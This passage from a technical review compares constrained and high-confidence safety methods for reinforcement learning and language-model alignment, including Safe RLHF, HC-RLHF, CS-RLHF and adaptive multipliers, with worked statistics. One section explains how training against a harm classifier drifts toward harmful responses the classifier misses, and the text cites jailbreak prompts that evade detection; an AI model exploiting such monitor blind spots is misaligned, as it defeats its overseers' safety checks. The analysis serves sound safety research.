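Satija and colleagues used records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into 25 actions. A policy earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. A separate penalty of 10 applied to each treatment that clinicians had given fewer than ten times in that state. New policies had to do at least as well as the clinicians on both measures.

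With all the weight on survival, the average estimates on held-out patients were:

| Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment measure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Unconstrained learner | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| Learner with estimated constraints, no margin | 91.62 | 15.18 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Held-out test, δ = 0.1 | 65.95 | 13.37 |

Requiring safety appears to reduce survival return by more than 30 points, nearly the entire gain over the clinicians. However, one of the certified entries, SPIBB's 66.11, comes with no stated confidence, because Satija and colleagues set δ to 1.0 and tuned only ε.

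The method with the held-out test did use δ = 0.1, but it probably returned the clinicians' own policy. Its results are the same across all ten splits of the data, and they don't change when the user gives weight to neither goal. The number 65.95 also appears elsewhere in the paper as the clinicians' survival return on a test set.

The loss was smaller when survival and rare treatments had equal weight. The held-out test then passed a policy with an estimated survival return of 86.37 and a rare-treatment measure of 2.58. The unconstrained learner scored 87.17 and 2.41 with the same weights, so certification lowered the survival return by less than one point. Most of the loss in the table therefore seems to come from a candidate policy that could not pass the test, rather than from the test itself. A Lagrangian method with its target set somewhat below the limit might have produced a better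 candidate.

These numbers are all off-policy estimates, because nobody treated a patient with the learned policies. Satija and colleagues used a *doubly robust* estimator, which predicts outcomes with a model and corrects the predictions using reweighted records. The correction relies on patients whose doctors did what the new policy recommends. On average, doctors had chosen the unconstrained learner's recommended treatment only 3% of the time. If that held at every step, about four of the 4,200 test patients would match its first two decisions and probably none would match the first three, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the model.

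The estimate of 97.68 is hard to believe. Each four-hour step multiplies the final reward by 0.99, so certain survival after an average stay of 57 hours is worth only about 87 points. A score of 97.68 would require almost every patient to survive and leave intensive care within about half a day. The scores of about 87 for equal weights are also close to the value of certain survival after an average stay. Doctors' choices may also reflect signs of illness missing from the records, which would bias the model further.

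A second estimator, a weighted version of the first, sometimes disagrees about whether a policy is even acceptable. These are the results for SPIBB with all the weight on survival, as ε allows larger departures from the clinicians:

| ε | Survival, standard estimator | Survival, weighted estimator | Rare treatments, standard | Rare treatments, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
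| 0.1 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 12.3 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |
| 1.0 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

Under the weighted estimator, the policy with ε = 1.0 stays within the limit of 13.58 on rare treatments, and its survival return is more than 20 points higher than that of the more cautious policy with ε = 0.01. Under the standard estimator, the policy with ε = 1.0 exceeds the limit, which would justify the more cautious choice.

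The safety finding is more reliable because it is partly about what the policies recommend. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often gave no vasopressors. The unconstrained learner recommended them in 562 of these states, with a large dose in 295. SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93. SPIBB therefore stays closer to normal practice, but this doesn't show that more patients would survive.

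### Evidence from other groups

The closest tests from outside the Seldonian group concern methods that limit an upper estimate of the cost. *COptiDICE* (2022) introduced one such method and compared it with others, including a version of SPIBB with a Lagrange multiplier, on randomly generated CMDPs with varying numbers of trajectories. When the data came from a policy that broke the cost limit, the method with the upper estimate generally met the limit, while all the others exceeded it badly. So staying close to the old policy, as SPIBB does, gives little protection if that policy is itself unacceptable.

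*Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran a similar test with a cost limit of 0.1. The conservative version of COptiDICE and the paper's own method, which penalises actions with sparse data, consistently met the limit even with few trajectories. These results support using a margin when data are scarce. However, both papers tested their own methods, and the second used only ten random seeds, too few to estimate a failure rate near 5%.

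*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies how to learn a safe policy from records that contain no violations. A Lagrangian method has nothing to penalise in such data, because every recorded cost is zero. Any candidate would also pass a t-test, because the average and spread of the costs are both zero, which makes the upper bound zero as well. Hoeffding's inequality would still leave a margin.

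### A fair comparison

A decisive experiment would give both families of methods the same data and the same number of settings to try, in a simulator where the true cost of every policy is known. The best policy should lie at the cost limit, because otherwise an optimiser with enough data would be safe anyway. The Lagrangian method should have a safety margin and the same fallback as the certified method, and the certified method should be allowed to use a Lagrangian candidate.

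A report on such an experiment would need to give the failure rate, return rate and average reward together, counting the fallback's reward whenever an algorithm returns nothing. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), from the Seldonian group, comes close by plotting failure rate, return rate and accuracy against the amount of data for several algorithms, including Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. HC-RLHF has since applied the held-out test to language models.

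Measuring a failure rate precisely also takes many runs. With 250 runs, an observed failure rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. An experiment would need about 800 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that an algorithm fails 7% of the time instead of the permitted 5%. That many runs take little compute for grid worlds and linear classifiers but a lot for large neural networks.

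## Evidence from training language models

Safety training for language models offers the closest comparison so far. The Lagrangian method Safe RLHF limits the expected harm of a model's responses. HC-RLHF keeps the Lagrangian training but tightens the limit and adds a safety test on held-out data, so it combines Lagrangian optimisation with a high-probability guarantee.

### Two scores and one multiplier

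In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model then learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high scores.

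A single score mixes helpfulness with safety. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used separate judgments of helpfulness and harm, and trained a cost model on the second kind. The language model π then has to solve

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ 0

where x is a prompt, y is a response, and r and c are the reward and cost scores. The KL term measures how far π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β is the price of moving. Without this term, training often finds poor responses that happen to score well.

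The constraint limits only an average. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that a per-response limit would have to hold for every response the model could write, which is hard to achieve with a neural network.

Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier λ by dual ascent and estimates E[c] with a moving average of recent cost scores. It also divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, so a λ of 4 puts 20% of the weight on reward and 80% on cost without making the updates larger. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) applied this method to Alpaca-7B, and the costs of the model's responses to adversarial prompts shifted downwards. The paper also released the human judgments that several later studies use.

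### A pessimistic limit, then a test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, made two changes to Safe RLHF. During training, HC-RLHF requires

mean cost + K · standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

where τ is the limit. After training, the model has to pass the usual Seldonian safety test on held-out prompts, with a t-test bound on its average cost. The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, whatever errors those contain.

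The factor K has two parts:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m

Here B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of prompts in the test, and t is about 1.3 for δ = 0.1. The first part allows for noise in the batch, and the second is twice the margin that the test will add. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment.

The first part of K is much larger than the second. With 4,000 test prompts, the test adds a margin of 0.02 standard deviations, so the second part is 0.04. Each of four processors generated 32 responses per step, so B may be 128. In that case, the first part is about 0.46 and K is about 0.5, roughly 25 times the test's margin. Even if B counts all 1,024 recent costs that the algorithm stores, K is about ten times that margin.

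A candidate's chance of passing depends on how far its true average cost lies below the limit:

| Distance below the limit, in standard deviations | Chance of passing with 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 49% |
| 0.04 | 89% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% |

Most candidates would thus pass with the second part of K alone. With the first part added, the test should reject almost no candidates unless training falls well short of its target.

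The pessimistic limit also changes which responses the model learns to avoid, because the standard deviation grows when some responses are much worse than others. With K = 0.5, the penalty for an extra unit of cost is λ for a response of average cost, 1.5λ for a response one standard deviation worse, and 0.5λ for a response one standard deviation better. This brings HC-RLHF closer to methods that focus on the worst responses, such as RAD.

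### No failures in 30 trials

To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues trained the smallest of their three models, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times. Each trial used a resampled data set of 1,000 prompts, a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out data set.

Thirty independent trials without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the permitted 10%. But the resampled data sets drew on the same pool of prompts, so the trials were not independent and the true bound is looser. The limit may also have been easy to meet, since in later work on RAD, Chittepu and colleagues found that a similar model had an average cost of about 0 before any safety training. Safe RLHF was not part of the 30 trials and might also have met the limit every time.

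A second experiment did test both Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF, using Llama-3.2-3B with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. Each method was run once at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). Safe RLHF met the first three and broke the two strictest. HC-RLHF met all five, which shows that a model could meet even the strictest limit but Safe RLHF's training failed to find such a model.

This agrees with the theory, since a method that aims exactly at the limit should often miss it. Five runs per method are too few to support a stronger conclusion. A method that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of completing five runs without a failure. If the two failures were distributed at random among the ten runs, there would be a 22% chance that both were Safe RLHF's. The results record only whether each model met the limit, so a narrow miss counts the same as a large one.

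### Why the responses improved

Chittepu and colleagues also had a language model compare the two methods' responses to 100 test prompts. They label the model GPT-4 in their tables, but it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

| Model and criterion | Preferred HC-RLHF | Tie | Preferred Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
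| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

If the methods were equally good, helpfulness results this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. For harmlessness, the figures are about 6% for Llama and 10% for Qwen, so the evidence for a safety gain is weaker.

The safety test can't have produced any of these gains, because accepting a model does not change its responses. The pessimistic limit could explain the gain in harmlessness. It is less likely to explain the gain in helpfulness, because tightening a constraint can't raise the best achievable value of the same objective. Yet on prompts where both responses were safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's response higher 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B.

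The reinforcement learning algorithm may account for part of this, because the comparison changed both the algorithm and the constraint. Safe RLHF uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network to predict future rewards. HC-RLHF instead generates two responses to each prompt and uses the score of one as the baseline for the other.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini rated responses from many methods, and its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini seems to judge overall quality when rating either trait, so its helpfulness and harmlessness scores for HC-RLHF partly measure the same thing.

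### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

Other groups have tried to improve on Safe RLHF while still limiting the expected cost. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that Lagrangian guarantees hold only on average over training, and that nobody can average the parameters of a large network. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps λ fixed and applies the penalty only above the limit d:

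maximise J_R − λ · max(0, J_C − d)

where J_R and J_C are the expected reward and cost. In the two-action example from earlier, any λ above 2 makes the best policy take the risk exactly 25% of the time. Below 25%, more risk earns more reward at no penalty, and above 25% the penalty outweighs the gain. An ordinary fixed penalty needs the exact value of λ, whereas this one only has to be large enough.

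The theorem behind CS-RLHF bounds how far the best penalised model can exceed the limit. A model that meets the limit has no penalty, so the best penalised model can exceed it only if the extra reward at least offsets the penalty, which is λ times the violation. The extra reward can't exceed the range of possible rewards, so the violation is at most that range divided by λ. With rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 20, the violation is at most 0.1. The printed theorem divides the largest absolute reward by λ instead. This gives 0.05, which is too small by a factor of two because the rewards can be negative.

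Despite the word "certifiable", this guarantee has no stated confidence level. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the true expected cost is known. Pandit and colleagues note that their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each response. In practice, they choose a moderate λ by experiment.

CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model. Pandit and colleagues argue that pairwise comparisons can give a harmless response a high cost merely because the alternative was even safer, so they train their cost model on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. People compared CS-RLHF's responses with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. They preferred CS-RLHF's for harmlessness by 677 to 455, with 40 ties, and for helpfulness by 602 to 503. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, CS-RLHF's own cost model rated 106 of its responses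 safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's.

These gains are large, but both the cost model and the penalty changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed penalty. CS-RLHF clearly led SACPO, another constrained method, in helpfulness, but led only slightly in harmlessness, with 554 wins and 509 losses.

### Fewer models to train

Du and colleagues want to save memory. Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the final language model, while their method trains only two models. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the fact that the best model for a reward r satisfies

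r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

so the change in a response's probability reveals its reward. The method has three steps:

1. Train one model with DPO on the helpfulness comparisons.
2. Train a second model on the harm comparisons, using the first model's probabilities in place of a reward model and the current λ as the price of harm.
3. Adjust λ according to the second model's estimated cost, and repeat step 2.

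Suppose β is 1, and response A is one point more helpful than response B but 0.8 points more harmful. The first model multiplies the original odds of A against B by e¹, or about 2.7. At λ = 2, A's net score relative to B is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so the second model should multiply the original odds by e^−0.6, or about 0.55.

Du and colleagues prove bounds on both the lost reward and the constraint violation. These bounds depend on how well the comparisons cover the responses the model might give, but a version of the method that collects new comparisons during training removes this dependence. In their experiments, the method did better than SACPO and about as well as P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO that has no such guarantees.

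### When normalisation cancels the multiplier

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This normalization avoids the need for PPO's separate value network but can interfere with a Lagrange multiplier.

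Suppose two responses to a harmful prompt have harm scores p of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward before any penalty is 1 − p, which gives 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting a penalty of λp with the multiplier λ = 4 changes the rewards to 0 and −2. After normalisation both pairs become +1 and −1, so the multiplier has no effect on the update. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) reports that this happened in training, where the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 and harm did not fall.

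In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) normalise reward and cost separately before combining them using λ. They tested this on school mathematics problems, where the model had to give short answers subject to constraints on correctness and format. With a seven-billion-parameter model, 88.7% of answers were correct, compared with 73.1% when they combined reward and cost before normalising. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier reached 89.1% but needed an extra network and produced longer answers.

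They also trained a vision-language model to plan routes for a car, with three requirements that it should meet 99% of the time. These are the results on real test scenes:

| Requirement | Before constrained training | Constrained GRPO | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 95.3% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Staying on the drivable area | 78.9% | 92.8% | 89.1% |
| Correct driving direction | 97.8% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

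Constrained GRPO raised all three rates but reached none of its targets. The model would have failed a held-out test on these scenes. PPO met only the direction requirement.

Han applied a similar method to a vision-language model that receives harmful requests in text and images, with limits of 10% each on harmful help and refusals of legitimate requests. The scoring model overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the second limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, and its multiplier kept rising. Correcting the scores with labelled responses solved this. On 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts, the harm rate averaged 8.9% over three runs with standard GRPO, 7.6% with the uncorrected limits and 4.8% with the corrected ones.

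Harm was already below 10% without any limit, so this result shows that the multiplier reduces harm but not that it enforces the limit. When Han tightened the limit to 5%, the harm rate on held-out prompts was 6.5%. The training and held-out prompts came from different mixtures, which may explain the excess.

### Choosing the multiplier after training

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and apply the multiplier when it answers. Their method, LARA, can generate several responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest r − λc. To choose λ, it uses the formula for the best model at each value:

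π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β)

When β is above zero, each λ has exactly one such model, and that model's expected cost never rises as λ increases. A binary search on a small set of prompts can therefore find the λ at which the estimated cost equals the limit.

The KL term also removes the tie in the two-action example. If the starting policy takes the risk half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy at λ = 2.11 takes it 25% of the time, so there is no need to average over past policies. This weakens Pandit and colleagues' objection to Lagrangian methods, although training a large network may still fail to reach the optimum.

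On 1,024 prompts, picking the best of several responses with the calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall. The study did not include HC-RLHF, so it can't show whether the test or the pessimistic limit would have improved on Safe RLHF's balance.

LARA's finite-sample theorem bounds the error in λ rather than the probability of exceeding the limit. The bound is also far too loose to use. With reward and cost scores between −1 and 1, a maximum λ of 2 and β = 1, reducing just one of the bound's terms to 0.1 would require more than 600 billion responses per prompt.

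A test could supply the missing guarantee without retraining the language model. For any fixed set of responses to a prompt, raising λ never makes LARA choose a more harmful one. A developer could therefore list values of λ from strictest to loosest and apply the fixed-sequence testing described earlier, using the same held-out responses to test every value.

### Separating pessimism from the test

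The evidence on HC-RLHF leaves open how much each of its two changes contributes. An experiment could separate them without training any model twice:

1. Divide a large pool of prompts into separate data sets. The 76,000 prompts from the five-limit experiment would give 76 sets of 1,000.
2. On each set, hold back some prompts and train three models with the same optimiser. One has the exact limit on average cost, one has a lower limit on average cost, and one has the limit on the mean plus K standard deviations.
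3. Measure each model's true average cost on a much larger sample.
4. Apply the same safety test to every model, and calculate the failure rates with and without it.

Comparing the three kinds of model before the test would show the effect of pessimism, and whether using the standard deviation has any benefit beyond that of a lower limit. Comparing the same models before and after the test would show what the test adds. The limit should be one that is hard to meet with Safe RLHF, such as −9.

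If training reaches its targets, about half the models trained to the exact limit should violate it without the test. With the test at δ = 0.1, no more than about 10% should violate it, but most runs would return no model. A margin as wide as HC-RLHF's should prevent nearly all violations even without the test. The most informative case is a margin about twice the test's own, where some candidates would still fail the test and the model would lose less helpfulness than with HC-RLHF's margin. Thirty data sets would be enough to distinguish a 50% violation rate from a 10% one.

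Chittepu and colleagues suggest falling back on the base model when a run returns nothing, but the base model's average cost is near 0, so it would break a limit of −9. A more cautious model that had already passed a test at that limit would be a better fallback.

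## What happens when the assumptions fail

Whether a safety test is worth the data it uses and the models it rejects depends partly on how well its guarantee holds when its assumptions are false. For HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues assume that the average cost in the safety test follows a normal distribution and that prompts after release come from the same source as before. They also measure harm by the scores of a learned cost model, and their guarantee covers only the finished model. A certificate with so many conditions could give false comfort, but methods that limit expected cost depend on most of the same conditions.

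### Rare and severe harm

Suppose a model causes harm of size 1,000 with probability 0.0005 and no harm otherwise. Its average harm is 0.5, five times a limit of 0.1. Yet 61% of the time, a sample of 1,000 cases contains no harm. The t-test's upper bound is then zero, as for the violation-free records described earlier, and the model passes, even though the user accepted only a 5% risk of this error. The bootstrap, another approximate method that Thomas and colleagues mention, redraws samples from the observed cases, so it would also produce only zeros.

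More data helps only once harmful cases start to appear in the sample. The next table shows how often the t-test would pass a model that causes the same harm in slightly more than 1 in 10,000 cases, just over the limit.

| Test cases | Harmful cases expected | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 20% |
| 300,000 | 30 | 8% |

Hoeffding's inequality avoids this failure because its margin depends on the largest possible cost rather than the spread of the sample. If no cost can exceed 1,000, the margin for 1,000 cases is about 39, and the model fails the safety test even if the sample contains no harm. But a harmless model fails too, and reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 150 million cases.

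A known maximum cost also allows a test that needs far fewer cases. If no cost exceeds 1,000, the average can exceed 0.1 only if more than 1 in 10,000 cases cause harm. By the rule of three, 30,000 cases without harm exclude that at 95% confidence, but the model fails the test if even one case is harmful.

Both tests depend on the assumed maximum harm being correct. If a harm of size 100,000 were possible, a rate of just over one in a million would push average harm over the limit, and a sample of 30,000 cases would have a 97% chance of containing no such harm. Without a maximum, no amount of data can certify that average harm is within the limit, because a rarer and larger harm may always be missing from the sample.

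A Lagrangian method trained on the same 1,000 cases would do no better. In 61% of data sets, no case would have a cost, so the multiplier would stay at zero. The method has an advantage if it can draw 1,000 new cases every round, as in a simulator. The multiplier then falls slightly in 61% of rounds but rises by at least nine times as much in the others, so it tends to increase until the policy changes. Dual ascent doesn't need normally distributed costs for this, but a developer who wants to certify the final policy still has to choose a valid bound.

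### When users or conditions change

A safety test certifies a model for the population that supplied the test data. Suppose a model harms 5% of people in group A and 15% in group B, and the limit is 10%. If 30% of users are in group B, the overall rate is 8% and the model is acceptable. If group B later grows to 60% of users, the overall rate rises to 11%, even though the rate within each group hasn't changed. More test data from the original population would not have prevented this.

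*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the Seldonian test to changes of this kind. Its algorithm, Shifty, reweights the held-out cases to represent the future population. In this example, it multiplies each cost by the group's future share divided by its current share. The weights are 0.57 for group A and 2 for group B, and the weighted average is 11%, the correct value for the future population. The weights also add noise, which widens the t-test's margin from 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points with 1,000 cases.

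If the user knows only a range for the future shares, such as 20% to 60% for group B, Shifty searches for the mix with the highest upper bound and applies the test to that mix. The search is numerical, so the guarantee also depends on the search finding that mix.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on census records and on the Brazilian grade data described earlier. In the census task, a classifier had to predict high incomes without treating Black and white people too differently, while the proportions of men and women changed. Models from earlier algorithms, including ordinary Seldonian ones and Fairlearn, sometimes became unfair after the change. Shifty's models stayed fair, and with enough data they were as accurate as models without a guarantee. Shifty rarely returned "no solution found".

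These experiments resampled fixed sets of records so that the change met Shifty's assumptions exactly, but real changes may not meet them. Shifty assumes that the people within each group stay the same. If the harm rate in group B rose from 15% to 20%, reweighting would not account for it. Shifty also assumes that the user's range contains the true mix of groups. Every group must appear in the original data, because calculating a group's weight involves dividing by its share of that data.

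Two recent papers study which properties still hold after a change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a fair model as one whose predictions stay stable when the mix of groups changes. Its guarantees cover a range of mixes, so they don't require knowing which one will occur. In the example above, the two groups' harm rates differ by 10 percentage points, so moving 30% of the population from A to B raises the overall rate by 3 points. If the rates differed by 2 points, no change in the mix could raise the overall rate by more than 2 points.

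*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers changes within groups, such as a disease becoming more common in one of them. Suppose 10% of each of two groups is sick, and a classifier flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in both, so it flags 18% of each group. If the share of sick people in one group rises to 30%, the classifier flags 34% of that group, and a limit on the difference between the groups' flagging rates may no longer hold. But the error rates among the sick and among the healthy are unchanged. The paper proves that equalized odds, which compares these error rates, carries over exactly under this kind of change. A user who expects it can choose a constraint that will still hold afterward.

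Neither approach protects against users who look for weaknesses. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common after release and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

Expected-cost methods also depend on conditions staying the same. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight constrained algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each policy learned from one patient and then treated patients it had never seen. The targets were to keep blood sugar in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. These are the results for two of the algorithms:

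| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |

On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets for the training patients and missed both for the new ones. The eighth performed poorly for both groups.

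These policies would probably also have passed a held-out test on further days from the same patient. To certify a policy for other people, a developer has to sample patients as well as days, and the nine new patients for each type of diabetes would be too few. Even if all nine had met the targets, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 28% of patients would miss them.

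As a remedy, the diabetes study added a shield, which predicts a patient's blood sugar after each possible recommendation and makes dangerous ones less likely. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield raised the share of time their blood sugar stayed in the target range by about 14 percentage points with both algorithms in the table. Without pumps, the gain was about 5 points, and blood sugar became more variable with the Lagrangian method.

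The shield's own guarantee assumes that the predictor is unlikely to overestimate blood sugar by more than a known amount, which may be false for an unusual patient. The guarantee also covers each recommendation separately. If the predictor makes such an error with probability α for each of k recommendations, choosing among those that look safe could fail with probability up to kα, due to the same selection effect as before.

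### A multiplier that adapts after release

A certificate can't respond to change, but a Lagrange multiplier can keep adjusting after release. This idea fits in-context reinforcement learning, in which a policy adapts to a new task by using its history of actions and results as input, without changing its parameters. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added costs and budgets to this setting. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, then added a multiplier that changes during deployment. Their method, A-Lag, updates it after each episode:

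λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η · (cost of episode k − budget) / B_max

B_max is the largest budget used in training, and λ must stay between zero and a cap. A-Lag multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost) and rescales, so a larger λ shifts the policy towards actions with lower predicted cost.

The update rule implies a limit on overspending without assuming anything about the environment. Overspending always raises λ unless λ is at its cap. If the cap never cuts an increase short, the net overspending in one deployment can't exceed B_max × cap / η. A-Lag sets η equal to the cap, so the limit is B_max, which averages 2% of the largest budget per episode over 50 episodes. However, episodes under budget can offset episodes over budget in this sum, and the limit no longer applies if even the strongest penalty doesn't reduce costs enough.

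Kwon and colleagues tested A-Lag on unseen tasks in five simulated environments. Its average cost was lower than that of a similar policy without the multiplier in all five, but it earned less reward in four. The loss was 5–7% in three environments and 18% in Ant, where a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a hidden speed limit. The results for Ant and for HalfCheetah, another running robot, show why average cost isn't enough to judge safety:

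| | Ant, no multiplier | Ant, A-Lag | HalfCheetah, no multiplier | HalfCheetah, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes over budget | 35.6% | 18.4% | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Average excess in those episodes | 6 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Average excess over all episodes | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

In Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often but by twice as much. Most of the drop in frequency occurred without the multiplier, since A-Lag's own policy exceeded the budget in only 21.0% of episodes with λ fixed at zero. Letting λ adapt lowered this to 18.4% but raised the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23.

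A-Lag's multiplier starts at zero in every deployment and rises only after an episode goes over budget, so it can't prevent harm in the first episode. This may be acceptable for a robot that sometimes runs too fast, but not for a harm that should never happen twice. A-Lag also predicts only an action's immediate cost, whereas *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses predicted future costs to filter actions. Kwon and colleagues state that A-Lag doesn't guarantee staying within the budget.

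A developer could test an adaptive policy before release, but the test would have to include the adaptation. In Ant, the adapting multiplier raised the average cost, so a certificate for the policy at λ = 0 would not cover A-Lag. One solution is to treat a whole deployment, with all its updates, as a single test case.

### When the cost model is wrong

If a cost model understates average harm by b, a model that passes the safety test satisfies

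true average harm = measured average harm + b ≤ d + b

with the stated confidence, so the certified limit is really d + b. More test prompts reduce the statistical margin but leave b unchanged. Lagrangian methods have the same problem, because dual ascent brings the measured cost to d and the true harm to about d + b.

Training can also increase b. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of harmful responses and has no false alarms. If it measures a harm rate of 8%, the true rate is 10%. But training against this classifier favours the harmful responses that it misses. If it misses 60% of the trained model's harmful responses, the true rate is 20% when the measured rate is still 8%. A developer who estimated b from the original model's responses would therefore underestimate the trained model's harm rate.

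HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would leave these comparisons unchanged but raise the average cost by 5, so a limit of zero doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms, which HC-RLHF omits, that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down. Safe RLHF therefore has a better-defined limit, although it provides no certificate.

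A developer can avoid relying on the cost model's accuracy by using it only in training and having people judge the finished model's responses in the safety test. If errors in the cost model made the finished model unsafe, it would probably fail the test instead of receiving a false certificate. People make mistakes too, so b may not disappear completely.

### Harm during training

A test before release doesn't cover the policies that ran earlier. This matters if the algorithm has to try out policies on real people, but not if it learns only from old records, because then no new policy runs until one has passed the test.

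Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that runs during training to stay within the limits on expected harm. Their method, ZO-LBPG, replaces the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier. For a single cost limit, the objective is

maximise J_R(π) + η · log(d − J_C(π))

As the expected cost approaches the limit, the logarithm of the remaining margin falls towards minus infinity. In the two-action example, the best policy under the barrier takes the risk with probability 0.25 − η/2. With η = 0.1, it takes the risk 20% of the time and has an expected reward of 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the best policy within the limit. The barrier acts like a multiplier equal to η divided by the remaining margin, which is 0.1/0.05 = 2 in this case. This multiplier rises as the policy approaches the limit,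 whereas dual ascent raises its multiplier only after a violation.

Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and ask evaluators whether each response is acceptable. Use their answers to estimate the margin below the limit, and subtract an allowance for error.
2. Change the policy slightly in many random directions and generate new responses with the same random seeds. Evaluators compare these with the original responses, which shows how helpfulness and harm change in each direction.
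3. Update the policy in the direction that most improves the objective, with a step small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half.

The changes in the second step are small enough to keep the trial policies within the limits as well. Over T rounds, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − Tδ. For a total risk of 5% over 2,000 rounds, δ has to be 0.0025%.

The guarantee has its own assumptions. Training must start from a policy known to be safe, and the developer must know how quickly harm can change with the parameters. Whenever any harms are close to their limits, some small change to the policy must reduce all of them at once. The method doesn't need a cost model, but it assumes a known formula that links harm to evaluators' answers. If evaluators are more lenient than the formula implies, the method overestimates the margin and the error b reappears.

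Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with a primal-dual method on a small artificial problem and on Qwen2.5-3B, with simulated evaluators in both. A negative margin means a policy broke a limit.

| Experiment | Primal-dual policies over the limit | Worst margin, primal-dual | Worst margin, ZO-LBPG |
|---|---|---|---|
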